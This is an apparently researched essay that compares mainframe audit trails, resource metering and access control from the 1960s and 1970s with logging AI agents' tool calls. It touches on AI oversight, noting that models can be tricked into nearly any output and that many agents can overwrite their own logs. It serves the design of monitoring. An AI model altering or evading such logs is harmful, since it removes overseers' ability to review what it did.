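# Computer-centre audit trails and resource metering as a model for logging AI agents' use of tools and data

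## What is an audit trail, and what is an AI agent?

An audit trail is a log (a record of events written as they happen) complete enough for someone to reconstruct who did what to which file or resource, and when. Operators of large shared computers began to keep such records in the 1960s, alongside meters for each customer's machine time and rules on which files each customer could open. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task. An organisation that lets agents work on its files faces the same questions as the manager of a computer centre in 1970 about who used the machine, what they opened, and whether they had permission.

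Many logs record too little to serve as an audit trail. An entry showing that somebody ran the billing program at 10:14 does not show whose bill changed. For a database, NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency, suggests recording the individual rows and columns that a user read, changed or deleted, and not only that the database program ran. Bishop, in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, proved that a complete log needs a record of the system's starting state, an entry for every later change to the part that matters, and entries that each fit only one possible event. Similarly, the deposits and withdrawals on a bank statement give the balance only if the reader has the opening figure and no line is missing. Bishop noted that most systems that log changes leave out the starting state or assume it was secure.

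### The shared mainframe

Early computers were expensive and spent much of their time idle. In the 1950s, according to IBM's *Time-sharing*, a machine often waited while a user entered code or a printer caught up. Computer centres responded with batch processing, in which staff collected jobs and ran them as a group. Users carried their jobs to the centre by hand. *Principles of Time Sharing* (Cluff, 1969) also describes a remote version, in which users sent jobs over a communication line. Users waited hours or days for results in centres where staff first copied the punched cards to tape on a smaller machine and later sorted the printouts by hand, according to IBM's introduction to the operating system for its System/360 mainframes (1971).

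Two techniques let many people use one machine at once. In multiprogramming, the machine holds several jobs, and when one has to wait for input or output, another gets the processor, as Ware (1970) explained in a report on computer security for the US Defense Department. Time-sharing interrupts every job at intervals and gives each a turn, so a person typing at a terminal rarely notices the other users. MIT opened its time-sharing system, CTSS, to users in 1963. By 1971 IBM's operating system could run steps from as many as 15 jobs concurrently.

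A job usually arrived as a deck of punched cards. One card named the job, others named the program for each step, and a "data definition" card identified each file the step would use. IBM called a file a dataset. *Systems Capacity for Data Security* (Gotlieb and Hume, 1972), written for the Canadian government, explained that a file of personal data consists of records, one for each person, which are divided into fields such as a name or an address. Several jobs could read one dataset on disk at the same time. If a job was going to change it, the operating system held that job back until the earlier ones had finished with the dataset.

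The processor stopped users' programs from interfering with one another. The operating system ran in supervisor state, in which the processor would carry out any instruction. Users' programs ran in problem state, in which instructions for input, output or storage protection produced an error. A program that needed a record from disk therefore had to issue a supervisor call, which interrupted the program and passed control to the operating system. The operating system dealt with the request and returned control. Users' programs could not overwrite the memory that held key parts of the operating system, although this protection was optional in one of the two configurations IBM described.

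Every read and write was thus meant to go through one body of software that users could neither skip nor edit, which made it the obvious place to count things, check permissions and write log entries. Gotlieb and Hume pointed out that this design relied on an operating system without errors, "which unfortunately is never the case".

### The AI agent in the same terms

A language model on its own turns text into more text and cannot open a file. A tool call is a single request to a program or service outside the model, for example to read a file or query a database. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* (2026) defines it in much the same way.

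*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness first sends the model a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes about the user, and the user's request. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds.

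To act on someone's behalf, an agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account with an outside service. Designs differ on where to keep them. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an early version in which the harness, the log and the code that Claude wrote all shared one container with the credentials. Anthropic's engineers later separated these parts. Claude's code now runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to the tokens. For custom tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call.

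Pirch and colleagues match these parts to those of an operating system. Tool calls correspond to system calls (the modern name for supervisor calls), files to disk storage, and the harness to the kernel, the core that grants or refuses access. They treat the model as an untrusted user, because people can trick it into producing almost any output.

AI agent systems resemble the mainframe more closely in their roles than in the separation between those roles. On the mainframe, hardware stopped a user's program from reaching into the supervisor. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar systems. They found that in many agents of this kind, the model, the tools and the file access operate in a single zone of trust, and some of the security rules are only sentences in the model's instructions.

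### Correcting one customer record

Suppose that a wholesaler's database gives customer 2217 a credit limit of 50,000, and the right figure is 5,000.

To update a customer record on a mainframe in 1970, a clerk punches a card with the customer number and the new figure. The card goes into a deck that specifies the update program and the customer dataset. The operating system reads the deck, queues the job on disk and later starts it. The update program makes one supervisor call to read the record and another to write it back, and the clerk gets back a printed listing. A programmer fixed the order of these steps in advance, so running the same deck again would repeat them.

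With an agent, an employee types an instruction to change the limit for customer 2217 to 5,000.

1. The harness adds the instruction to the message list and sends the list to the model.
2. The model's output is a tool call to look up customer 2217.
3. The call may have to pass a gateway, a separate program that can check, refuse and record an agent's tool calls. The database then returns the record, and the harness adds it to the list.
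4. The model's next output is a tool call that sets the credit limit to 5,000. The database makes the change and returns a confirmation.
5. The model produces a sentence telling the employee that the figure is now correct.

Nobody wrote these steps in advance, and another run might begin with a search by company name or read forty records to find the right one. The employee may see only the closing sentence, because the settings determine how much of the exchange reaches the user. The model generates that sentence too, and it would read the same if the agent had transposed two digits and changed customer 2271's record instead.

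Settling the matter takes a record of the calls themselves. In Anthropic's hosted service that record is the session, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. (Append-only means that new entries can go on the end but nobody can change the earlier ones.)

### Metering, logging, restricting and reviewing

People often confuse four different jobs by calling them all auditing. One piece of software may do more than one of them. For example, System Management Facilities (SMF), the IBM mainframe component that writes accounting and activity records, both meters and logs. But each job meets a different need, and the mistaken change to customer 2271 shows what each can do alone.

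Resource metering measures how much processor time, storage, network traffic, model text or money each user or agent consumes. These measurements are enough for billing or enforcing a budget. IBM advised computer centres to price their resources so that users would share them. Metering can also hint at a security problem, and NIST mentions a sharp rise in disk use as one possible sign. It doesn't help in the case of customer 2271, because changing the wrong record uses the same amount of resources as changing the right one.

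Access logging records that the agent changed customer 2271's record, when it did so, and for which employee. If the entry also holds the values before and after the change, somebody can restore the old one. In the 1970s, "journaling" meant recording accesses and changes so that people could trace and undo them. The level of detail matters. In NIST's example, a logged delete command means little until the log also shows that the deleted file was itself a log.

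A log cannot stop anything directly, but it may discourage people from trying to get round the rules. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for makers and users of US military computers, this works only on people who know that the log exists and that others actively use it.

Access control restricts use through rules, enforced by software or hardware, on who may read, change or run what. In Gotlieb and Hume's scheme, the system handles each request by confirming the user's identity, looking the user up in a table of permissions, and then writing an entry in the log. They separated the right to read an item from the rights to change and delete it, and they wanted permissions to apply even to single fields. Permissions like these could let the wholesaler's agent change credit limits without letting it read home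 addresses. They would not prevent the error, because an agent permitted to change credit limits can change the wrong one. NIST makes the same point about a personnel office, where staff need access to the files they handle. Access control cannot stop a clerk from printing far more files than colleagues do, perhaps to sell the data, but the audit trail can reveal it. Without a log, nobody learns about refused requests. Gotlieb and Hume wanted every refusal logged, with an alarm if refusals became more frequent than ordinary mistakes would explain.

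The remaining task is to review the record, which is the only step Bishop calls "auditing". He compares it to checking the sheet on which a guard signs people in and out of a building. In the evening, a clerk crosses out everyone who has left, checks the remaining names against the list of people allowed to stay overnight, and calls the security office about anyone not on it. The clerk needs the guard's sheet to do this, and the sheet is of little use unless someone reviews it. For computers, the National Computer Security Center recommended a review at least once a week. A reviewer would catch the change to customer 2271 only by comparing it with what the employee had asked for, so the record has to include the instruction as well as the action.

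### Resisting changes and revealing them

A review of an audit trail is only as reliable as the trail itself, and an intruder has an obvious reason to edit it. A tamper-resistant log is hard to alter. Strict file permissions and write-once storage give some resistance, but someone who gets past them may leave no sign. A tamper-evident log may be easy to alter, but its design lets someone detect the change afterwards. For example, anyone can tear a page out of a ledger with numbered pages, but the gap in the numbers will show it.

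Gotlieb and Hume proposed a simple way to detect changes to data that ought to stay constant in a system that cannot prevent writing to it. The operator stores the sum of all the items, adds them up again later, and restores the data from a safe copy if the totals differ. However, raising one figure by 45,000 and lowering another by the same amount leaves the total unchanged, and a person who can rewrite the stored total can hide any change. NIST recommends protecting audit trails with digital signatures, which are much harder to forge, provided that the suspect cannot get the signing key. The National Computer Security Center observed that if an intruder stops the recording software, the long gap in the log is itself a warning.

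In an independent log, a system that the logged party cannot control writes and stores the entries. The 1987 guide mentions sending the audit trail to a separate, dedicated processor, but only as an option. It requires the recording mechanism to be part of the "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that enforce the security rules, where ordinary users can neither modify nor bypass it. This turns the mainframe arrangement, in which users' programs run in problem state and cannot reach the recorder, into a rule. The guide identifies the administrator, who could switch the recording off, as the main concern and advises giving the audit to somebody else.

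AI agents are not automatically prevented from changing their own logs. Anthropic keeps the session log outside the harness, but most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined write to a plain file that their own tools can overwrite. The computer centre's metering, logging, access control and review all have counterparts for agents. Which of them can be used unchanged, and which worked only because the user could not rewrite the log?

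## Why did computer centres begin to meter use and log file access?

Computer centres began to meter use because machine time was scarce and somebody had to pay for it. They had more varied reasons for logging file access. Accountants wanted to trace transactions once disks had replaced paper ledgers, the armed forces kept secrets on shared machines, new laws punished careless handling of personal data, and at least one university had lost research files. IBM's customers came to use the same records for billing and security, although the designers had chosen what to record with costs and performance in mind.

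### Rationing at MIT

Walden and Van Vleck write in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (2011) that MIT's Computation Center opened in 1957 and was short of machine time within two years. By 1963 it had an IBM 7094, a model that cost about $3.5 million. IBM gave MIT its large scientific computers free or at a discount and kept part of their time. MIT, IBM and a group of some 40 other New England colleges and universities each had one eight-hour shift a day. Van Vleck, who arrived as a student in 1961, remembers that operators had to stop whatever was running when a request came in to calculate handicaps for the yachts that IBM's president raced.

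In batch work, a small routine loaded with each job stopped it if it ran past its owner's time estimate. This method was unsuitable for dividing a month of terminal use among many people, so CTSS gave them allotments. In a staff memo, *Proposed changes to LOGIN and LOGOUT*, Spall (1965) set out a revised scheme. Each month, the leader of a group of users would receive a stock of machine time and storage space to divide among them. Every user would have a separate time allotment for each shift, as well as quotas for drum, disk and tape. Users who ran short could draw on the group's stock with the EXTEND command, and those with more than they needed could return the excess with DEPOSIT. A file would record the date and amount of each transfer.

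The login program would enforce the limits. For each shift, it would compare a user's console time (the time spent connected) with their remaining machine time multiplied by a set factor. With a factor of 10, a user with six minutes of machine time left could not log in after more than an hour at the console. CTSS could serve only about 30 people at once, so someone who sat thinking at a terminal took a place another user could have had. At the end of each allotment period, an administrator's program would block new logins, collect everyone's usage figures and clear them for the next period.

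These figures needed protection because they determined who could use the machine, and one user, Allan Scherr, altered his recorded usage. Spall considered it a security problem that CTSS kept all its accounting information in one place. She proposed a separate file for each user, private to one administrator and hidden from the ordinary file listing. The same file would hold the user's passwords and list the terminals where each password worked. Van Vleck recalls that in 1966 an administrator's mistake swapped the password file with the message of the day. Everybody who logged in saw everybody else's password until a user noticed and deliberately crashed the machine.

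### What SHARE asked IBM for

IBM announced the operating system for its System/360 mainframes on April 7, 1964. On June 15 a committee of SHARE, an association of organisations with large IBM computers, responded with a list of requirements that included standard job accounting. *The History of SMF* (Merrill, 1989) reprints that part of the list along with extracts from IBM's internal design documents.

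The committee argued that multiprogramming had made an old need more pressing. A clock is enough to work out the bill when a machine runs one job at a time, but when five jobs share it, the time between the start and end of one job also depends on the other four. IBM's designers dealt with this in March 1967 by adding the time a job used the processor to the time it spent on input or output without using the processor. The total is the time the job would take if it had the machine to itself. A job that computes for two minutes and then waits three minutes for its tapes counts as five minutes, even if it takes half an hour on a busy machine.

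SHARE wanted each record to list the job, programmer, date, processor time, equipment, memory, amount of printing and time spent waiting for an operator. It did not ask for the names of the files a job had read.

Bob Brockish, a former member of SHARE's executive board, joined IBM in 1966 and turned the list into a design. He told Merrill that IBM also had its own motive, to find out which of its programs customers used and how much. Some of his colleagues had already started a project to collect tapes of customers' printed output and count the programs that appeared in it. The main purposes of the new records, according to IBM's written objectives of November 1966, were to let a centre divide its costs fairly among the programs that ran there and to let its manager judge how well the centre was performing.

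Accounting also led the designers to log file names. In March 1967 they added a record for each dataset, with its name, its size and the number of times a job had read from it or written to it. They wanted to help centres charge for disk space and clear out old files. They also planned a program that would list expired datasets with the date somebody had last read each one. IBM dropped that program in 1969 but kept the records.

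Customers grew impatient in the meantime. Lora Steele, who handled IBM's relations with user groups, wrote in November 1967 that it had become "a ritual" for SHARE to request a presentation on the subject at every general meeting. Saul Schiffman, who managed the programming, had to fight over what to include in the log. He required anyone who wanted to add an item to show how they would use it. This cut hundreds of proposed items to 30 or 40, but it also excluded anything whose use nobody had yet thought of.

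According to *The History of SMF*, IBM first released System Management Facilities (SMF) in July 1969 and added the dataset records in June 1970. IBM's *Planning for System Management Facilities* (1969) lists four uses: accounting for jobs, monitoring them as they ran, accounting for datasets and tracking disk use. It does not list security, although a centre could add its own routines to reject jobs without proper identification.

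### The accountant's audit trail

Accountants had worried about untraceable changes to files since the first business computers with disks. IBM introduced one of these, the 305 RAMAC, in 1956, and commissioned Price Waterhouse to advise its customers. *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail* explains that earlier machines worked through sorted batches of cards or tapes, and each run left a physical record that an auditor could examine. The RAMAC could take a single customer's order, reduce the stock figure, print the invoice, charge the customer's account and update the sales totals in one uninterrupted operation, and the invoice might be the only paper it produced.

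Each new figure also erased the old one. If the wholesaler's clerk had changed the wrong credit limit on a RAMAC, the disk would have shown 5,000 for customer 2271 and no trace of the earlier amount. The machine had taken over the work of several clerks who used to check one another. Price Waterhouse therefore advised companies to separate the people who prepared the data from those who ran the machine and those who reviewed the results. It also recommended control totals, such as a department's independent sum of its cash deposits, which could be compared with the machine's total.

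All this advice concerned changes to the books. A control total would not have revealed that someone had read a customer's record without changing it.

### Classified files and personal data

For the armed forces, reading a file could be as serious as changing it. They had traditionally protected a computer by isolating it in a guarded place. Ware explained that the problem had not been urgent under simple batch processing because staff could also erase sensitive material from the machine between jobs and lock away the tapes. Remote terminals and simultaneous jobs removed both safeguards.

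In 1967, as military sites and contractors bought more shared machines, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up the task force whose report Ware edited. Its members considered hardware faults that might mix one user's data with another's, hidden entry points that programmers might leave in the software, and disloyal staff with security clearances. Their policy recommendations cover "system transaction accounting". They were trying to prevent very damaging losses, so they did not need an incident to justify the work.

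Two systems of the period had to address such concerns in practice. The System Development Corporation, which had several people on the task force, built ADEPT-50 so that users with different clearances could share an IBM mainframe. Multics, MIT's successor to CTSS, was meant to be a "computer utility" for a large and varied public, whose members would want to share some files and keep others private.

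Military secrecy and civilian privacy were closely related. Ware's account of deliberate attacks drew largely on a 1967 article about information privacy by Petersen and Turn, and he noted that companies with proprietary information had the same weak points. Gotlieb and Hume designed their scheme for personal files. However, Ware's report was classified until 1975, so few companies or universities could have learned from it.

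### Lost research data in Chicago

In the early 1970s, most companies with a mainframe had two or three hundred users, all of them employees, whereas users at the University of Illinois at Chicago Circle included undergraduates. Barry Schrager, who joined the university's computer centre as a systems programmer around the end of 1968, described the effects of having student users to a historian in *An Interview with Barry Schrager* (Schrager and Yost, 2012).

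At first, students crashed the system for sport. They would ask Eberhard Klemens, a programmer on Schrager's staff, to press Enter on their keyboard, and the machine would go down. Eventually they agreed that Klemens would take a copy of the machine's memory and tell them whether their idea would have worked, so they would not need to prove it by crashing the system.

The damage to data was more serious. Professors stored data for their classes to process, and students' programs overwrote it, "either by accident or purpose". Graduate students lost research data in the same way. IBM's operating system could protect a dataset with a password, but anyone who submitted a batch job had to give the password to the operators on a piece of paper. The system also kept all the passwords in readable form in a dataset called PASSWORD.

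Schrager had Klemens write code that intercepted any program's attempt to open, delete or rename a dataset. The second part of the dataset's name determined who had access. If it began with a pound sign, everybody could read the data but only the owner could change it, which suited the professors. If it began with a dollar sign, only the owner could read or change it, which suited the researchers. Schrager also wrote a program that checked users' identities and passwords and gave him "some concept of controls over who was doing what".

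Because of this work, Mary Lasky of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Bill Griffin of MITRE, a defence research organisation, pressed Schrager to start a security project at SHARE. His March 1974 paper, reprinted in *The Beginning of Data Security* (Williams and Schrager, 2012), dates the project's first investigation to a SHARE meeting in San Diego in December 1972. Universities, service bureaus, industry and the Defense Department sent people. They agreed that IBM's operating system gave them no worthwhile security, but they could not reconcile their requirements.

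### Did logging follow the losses?

Students' destruction of files explains how Schrager came to the subject, and therefore who led SHARE's project, but it explains much less about why computer centres logged file access. Schrager first responded by restricting access, and he did not describe keeping a log of who had opened which file. IBM had announced its dataset records for disk accounting in June 1970, more than two years before the San Diego meeting.

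In 1974, Schrager argued for journaling in the paper that presented SHARE's requirements for logging and access control. He cited new state and federal laws against disclosing confidential personal data, even through negligence. He also pointed to attackers who only wanted to disrupt a service and did not care about being caught, and to companies that had abandoned their manual backup systems. He expected detailed records of program changes to be more useful for finding and undoing errors than for tracking down violators. The records would also protect systems programmers, who could be blamed for almost any incident, by showing who was responsible.

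Both accounts of the losses rely solely on Schrager's memory about 40 years later, and they differ slightly. In the interview he allowed for accidents, while Williams writes only that students "started deleting and modifying" research data. Schrager said that nobody at the centre had thought about security before it installed TSO, IBM's time-sharing option, which he placed in 1969. Records for TSO first appear in the SMF manual of February 1971, so the losses may have happened a year or two later than he remembered. Schrager's 1974 paper is much firmer evidence for the start of SHARE's project, because he wrote it little more than a year afterwards.

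Schrager also believed that Chicago Circle had encountered the problem before other centres, which may be true of the SHARE members he knew. But Spall was concerned about the security of CTSS's accounts in 1965, and the Defense Department's task force began work in 1967.

### Billing records as evidence

Once centres had accounting records, their security staff began to use them too. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) describes an unnamed customer that collected SMF records from all its machines every day and ran its accounting programs on them. The customer used the same data to produce weekly or monthly reports of users who had opened datasets without permission, and it kept several years of the raw records on tape.

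Anderson wanted to use such data to catch people with stolen passwords. The computer cannot distinguish the thief from the real owner, but the thief's activity comes on top of the owner's and may fall at unusual times. One simple test compares a user's logins in each hour of the day with an earlier day or an average:

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², for the hours i = 1 to 24

Here Aᵢ is the usual number of logins in an hour and Bᵢ is the number in that hour on the day being checked. Someone who normally logs in twice at 9 a.m., and one day logs in twice at 3 a.m. instead, scores 4 + 4 = 8. Anderson tried this measure on five users and got scores of 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. He would have looked more closely at the users who scored 107 and 41, although a high score might only mean irregular working hours.

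The test works because billing and investigation both require a record of who used the machine and when. They differ in what else they require, and Anderson complained that accounting interests had decided what the systems collected. Some systems counted the records that a user read from and wrote to each dataset. Others gave only the total amount of data transferred, without separating reads from writes. Either is enough for a correct bill, but an investigator needs to know whether someone looked at the payroll or changed it. Anderson also wanted to know whether a user had run a program or had read and rewritten it as data. He considered the latter an almost certain sign of a break-in.

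Most systems did not record failed logins, because doing so on a large system would have taken too many resources. Such a log would also have been dangerous if it included mistyped passwords. Programmers who could reach a database's files directly often left no trace in the database application's log. The customer sent most of its audit reports to its own data processing staff, some of whom had this direct access, and seldom to the people whose data it was.

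Billing and security have nevertheless continued to draw on the same records. Durbin, Kinney and colleagues' *Guideline of Major Job Accounting Systems* (1978), a US government guideline, still classed SMF as an accounting system in its title. In its security guide for the OpenVMS operating system, HP describes a separate tool for security auditing, but also tells administrators to check the accounting reports for unfamiliar users, odd hours and unusual resource use. IBM filled some of the gaps in its accounting log by adding security records. RACF, the access-control product it introduced in 1976, writes SMF entries identifying users who make unauthorised requests, according to IBM's *Record type 80*. The list of uses for the data in IBM's *Introduction to SMF* now begins with billing users and ends with maintaining system security.

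## How did a mainframe record and restrict the files a job opened?

On an IBM mainframe of the early 1970s, a centre could restrict a job's access to a dataset by having its own code check the job's cards before the job ran, but SMF recorded the job's use of the dataset only after the job had finished with it. ADEPT-50, the military time-sharing system, checked and recorded each file as a program opened it. In December 1973 SHARE asked IBM for a single place to make decisions about access. The two rival products that followed treated unlisted files in opposite ways.

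### One job's trail through SMF

Suppose that the wholesaler's job to correct customer 2217's credit limit has two steps. The first changes the customer dataset in place. The second makes a backup: it copies the customer dataset, deletes the previous backup and gives the new copy the old backup's name. According to IBM's *OS SMF* (1973), a centre that had switched on every type of record would get these:

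| Event | Record | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The job starts | Type 20 | Job name, programmer's name, account numbers |
| Step 1 closes the customer dataset after updating it | Type 15 | Dataset name, device, number of input and output operations |
| Step 1 ends | Type 4 | Program name, start and end times, processor time, memory |
| Step 2 closes the customer dataset after reading it | Type 14 | Same as type 15 |
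| Step 2 closes the new copy after writing it | Type 15 | As above |
| Step 2 deletes the old backup | Type 17 | Dataset name, disk |
| Step 2 renames the new copy | Type 18 | Old name, new name, disk |
| Step 2 ends | Type 4 | As above |
| The job ends | Type 5 | Total processor time, number of steps, how the job ended |

Every record carried its type number, the date, and the time in hundredths of a second. The records of one job also shared the job's name and the time the card reader read it, so an investigator could pick them out of a tape holding a whole day's work.

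SMF wrote a type 14 record if the program had opened the dataset only to read it, and a type 15 if it had asked for any access that allowed writing, whether or not it went on to change anything. The count of input and output operations was little help in telling whether it had. IBM warned that the count could vary between runs of the same job, and if a step opened a dataset twice, the second record's count included the operations from the first.

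These records would not have revealed that the clerk had changed customer 2271 by mistake. SMF counted the punched cards that a step read as data but did not copy their contents, so the records would have been the same whichever customer number was on the card. They were also weak evidence of who was responsible, because the programmer's name came from the job card, which the person submitting the job had punched. There was a separate field for the user's identity, but the centre had to write its own routine to fill it.

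SMF wrote type 14 and 15 records when the program closed the dataset or reached the end of a disk or tape. It therefore wrote neither if an attempt to open the dataset failed.

### Where a centre could stop the job

IBM provided six points, called exits, at which the operating system passed control to a routine of the centre's own. The routine looked at the job and returned a code that told the operating system whether to continue or cancel it. The exits came:

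- before the operating system interpreted each control card, and again before the job joined the queue
- at the start of the job
- at the start of each step
- when the job or a step ran over its processor time, or the job waited too long
- when a step produced more output than its card allowed
- at the end of each step and of the job

The card-reading exit was the obvious place to control access to files, because the data definition cards passed through it. IBM suggested in its 1969 planning manual that a routine there might check whether a job had authority to use its datasets. The sample routine that IBM supplied checked only memory, priority and running time. It looked up the job's account number in a table of permitted values and cancelled any job that requested other values.

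Programmers had to write these routines carefully. The routines became part of the operating system, so a mistake in one could crash the whole machine repeatedly.

A refusal at the card-reading exit could also go unrecorded. The job-end record had marks to show that a routine had cancelled the job at its start, or at the start or end of a step. By 1973 it had no such mark for the card-reading routine, and SMF wrote no job-end record for a job cancelled at that stage. A centre that wanted a list of refused requests had to make its routine write one. IBM reserved record types 128 to 255 for such purposes.

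None of the six exits ran when a program opened a dataset, whereas Klemens's code at Chicago Circle did. Checking the cards worked only for files that a job declared in advance. An AI agent chooses its files as it goes along, so a check at the moment of opening has a close equivalent for agents, but the card-reading exit does not.

### What the log cost

When IBM added the dataset records to the log in June 1970, it published a worked example of the space the log would need, which Merrill reproduces. In the example, each job has three steps, and each step reads two datasets and writes two. One job generates about 6,300 bytes of records. Over four hours, 48 jobs and the machine's own events fill about 311,000 bytes.

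Records of file access took up most of that space. In the revised example of 1973, a job produces 6,158 bytes, of which 5,184 are 18 dataset records of 288 bytes each. There are more records than datasets because SMF wrote extra ones when a dataset reached the end of a disk or tape. IBM estimated that an average job produced about 1,000 bytes without the dataset and disk records, so logging files made the log roughly six times as large.

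SMF usually wrote to one of two datasets on disk. When the first was full, it switched to the second, and the operator was supposed to copy the first to tape. If neither had room, SMF could not write its records but counted them. Once space became available, it wrote a "data lost" record with the number of missing records and the time the gap began.

In October 1969 IBM wrote that the loss of performance with all of SMF running "can be less than 5%". That estimate does not cover the dataset records, the bulkiest part of the log, which IBM released eight months later. The slowdown was also greater for a stream of short steps than for a few long ones, because SMF had more starts and ends to record.

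Merrill reports that by the mid-1970s, centres with several hundred people logged on to TSO had begun to notice the SMF log slowing them down. All records passed through a single queue. After writing each block, SMF moved the disk's arm to update the index of the disk's contents, which made the drive shake. In a 1977 plan, IBM estimated that each write took about 60,000 instructions and proposed to reduce this to about 2,500.

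### ADEPT-50: a check at every opening

*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes an operating system that the System Development Corporation wrote for an IBM System/360 Model 50. A program had to make an OPEN request before it could use a file, and the part of the system that handled OPEN decided whether to grant the request. The Defense Department had not yet approved the system for classified work when Weissman published the paper.

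ADEPT-50 gave every user, terminal, job and file a security profile with three parts:

- **Authority (A)** is a level: UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, in rising order.
- **Category (C)** is a set of up to 16 compartments, such as CRYPTO, that cut across the levels.
- **Franchise (F)** is a set of named users. For a file, it is the list of people who need to know what the file contains.

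A job did not simply inherit its user's clearance. When someone logged in, the system worked out the job's clearance from the user and the terminal together:

A(job) = min(A(user), A(terminal))

C(job) = C(user) ∩ C(terminal)

In words, the job got the lower of the two levels, and only those compartments that the user and the terminal had in common. It could then open a file if it met three conditions:

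A(job) ≥ A(file)

C(file) ⊆ C(job)

user ∈ F(file)

A job could open a file only if the job's level was at least as high as the file's, the job held every compartment the file belonged to, and the user was on the file's list. If the owner made the file public, the system skipped the list but still applied the other two conditions.

Weissman's example is a user with TOP SECRET authority who logs in at a SECRET terminal. The system stored the compartments as 16 binary digits, with a 1 for each compartment held:

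User: 1001 1001 0000 1101

Terminal: 0000 0000 0000 0010

The lower level is SECRET. The user holds seven compartments, and the terminal holds only the fifteenth, which the user lacks. No position has a 1 in both rows, so the job runs at SECRET with no compartments. From this terminal, the user cannot open a TOP SECRET file or a SECRET file that belongs to any compartment. The same person could open both at a suitably cleared terminal.

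Every program in the job ran with the job's clearance, whatever the program's own classification. An unclassified text editor could therefore work on a SECRET file. The centre did not need a separate copy of the editor for each level, but the editor could reach any file the job could.

A request to open a file had to specify reading, writing, or both. The need-to-know list could give different people different kinds of access. Once the file was open, the system allowed the program only the access it had requested, even if the user was entitled to more. Weissman pointed out that a programmer testing new code could open a valuable file for reading only, so that a bug could not overwrite it.

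### Classifying new files

A program that reads a SECRET file can write what it finds into a new one, and somebody has to decide how secret the new file is. According to Weissman, operations staff were afraid of too many files with needlessly high classifications, while security officers feared the reverse. ADEPT-50 settled the matter automatically by keeping a running record of the most sensitive material the job had opened. After the job opened its file number e, the system calculated:

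Aₕ(e) = max(Aₕ(e − 1), A(file))

Cₕ(e) = Cₕ(e − 1) ∪ C(file)

The level started at its lowest value and could only rise, while the set of compartments started empty and could only grow. Weissman called the result the "high-water mark", after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been.

If a job opened a CONFIDENTIAL file with no compartments and then a SECRET file in the CRYPTO compartment, any file it created afterwards was SECRET and CRYPTO, and private to the user, even if it contained nothing sensitive. The system repeated the calculation when the job closed the new file, in case the mark had risen since.

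The rule rarely set a classification too low, but it tended to set it too high for files created late in a long job. The system could not determine which earlier files a new one drew on, so it treated the new file as if it drew on all of them. Users could anticipate the problem because ADEPT-50 printed the current mark on their terminal about every 100 lines.

### ADEPT-50's audit trail

The same requests that triggered the checks also produced the log. A component called AUDIT made an entry when someone:

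- logged in or out
- opened, reopened, closed or deleted a file
- changed a file's access settings
- raised or lowered a job's clearance
- moved a job to another terminal or reclassified a device

Each time the system started, AUDIT also listed the terminals and their clearances, along with the names of the compartments. A later reader would need both lists to judge whether an entry showed a violation. AUDIT recorded restarts and when auditing stopped.

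AUDIT was meant to show whether anyone had broken the rules and, if so, how much secret material they had reached. It wrote entries to disk or tape as events happened, so that they would survive a crash. An SMF trail would have had a gap at the time of the crash, because SMF held its records in memory until it had a block to write and made no dataset record until the program closed the dataset.

Weissman estimated that AUDIT used under 1% of processor time, and that all the security controls together used 1 or 2%. IBM's 5% was an estimate of lost performance overall, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. Weissman wrote that AUDIT's main overhead was extra input and output, which a percentage of processor time may not fully reflect. But his team had used the audit records to find many small inefficiencies in the system, and he thought the net overhead of security might be zero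 or even negative.

The team had wanted to confine the security code to a small, separate part of the system that people could inspect closely. The code made up about a tenth of the system's 50,000 instructions, but Weissman admitted that too much of it had ended up scattered outside that part, which lengthened the testing and lowered his confidence in the result.

### Access lists in Multics

ADEPT-50's need-to-know lists named people individually. Multics, the MIT system designed for a large public, also had to give access to groups whose members might change. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) described how it did so in the summer of 1973.

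Every Multics user had a three-part identifier, made up of their name, their project and a compartment. Users were meant to choose the compartment for each session, but in 1973 Multics used the third part only to distinguish work at a terminal from jobs that ran in the user's absence. Under the full scheme, Jones, working on the inventory project in compartment "a", would be Jones.Inventory.a. Every file had an access list, and each entry gave an identifier and the permitted uses: read (r), write (w) or execute as a program (e). An asterisk stood for anything, so Jones.\*.\* gave Jones access from any project, and \*.Inventory.\* gave everyone on the inventory project access.

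If several entries matched, Multics applied the first. For example, a file might have this list:

Smith.Inventory.\* (none)

\*.Inventory.\* rw

Smith matches the first line and gets no access, while the rest of the project can read and change the file. The order matters, and users could easily have got it wrong, so Multics sorted the more specific entries to the top. Users also didn't have to write a list for every new file, because each directory had an initial list that Multics copied to any file created there.

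Anyone not on the list had no access. Saltzer justified this default by comparing the effects of mistakes. Forgetting to grant permission locks out somebody who ought to get in and who soon complains, whereas forgetting to refuse it lets in somebody who ought to stay out, and perhaps nobody notices. He acknowledged that the line excluding Smith broke this principle. The designers allowed it because the alternative was to list every other member of the project.

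Another of Saltzer's principles was to check every access against the user's current authority. ADEPT-50 applied its tests only when a program opened a file, because the overhead was then trivial compared with the reading and writing that followed. If an owner removed a colleague from the list of permitted users while the colleague had the file open, the change would not take effect until the next OPEN. Saltzer did not rule out remembering earlier decisions, but he wanted designers to work out how to update them when someone's authority changed.

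### SHARE's five requirements

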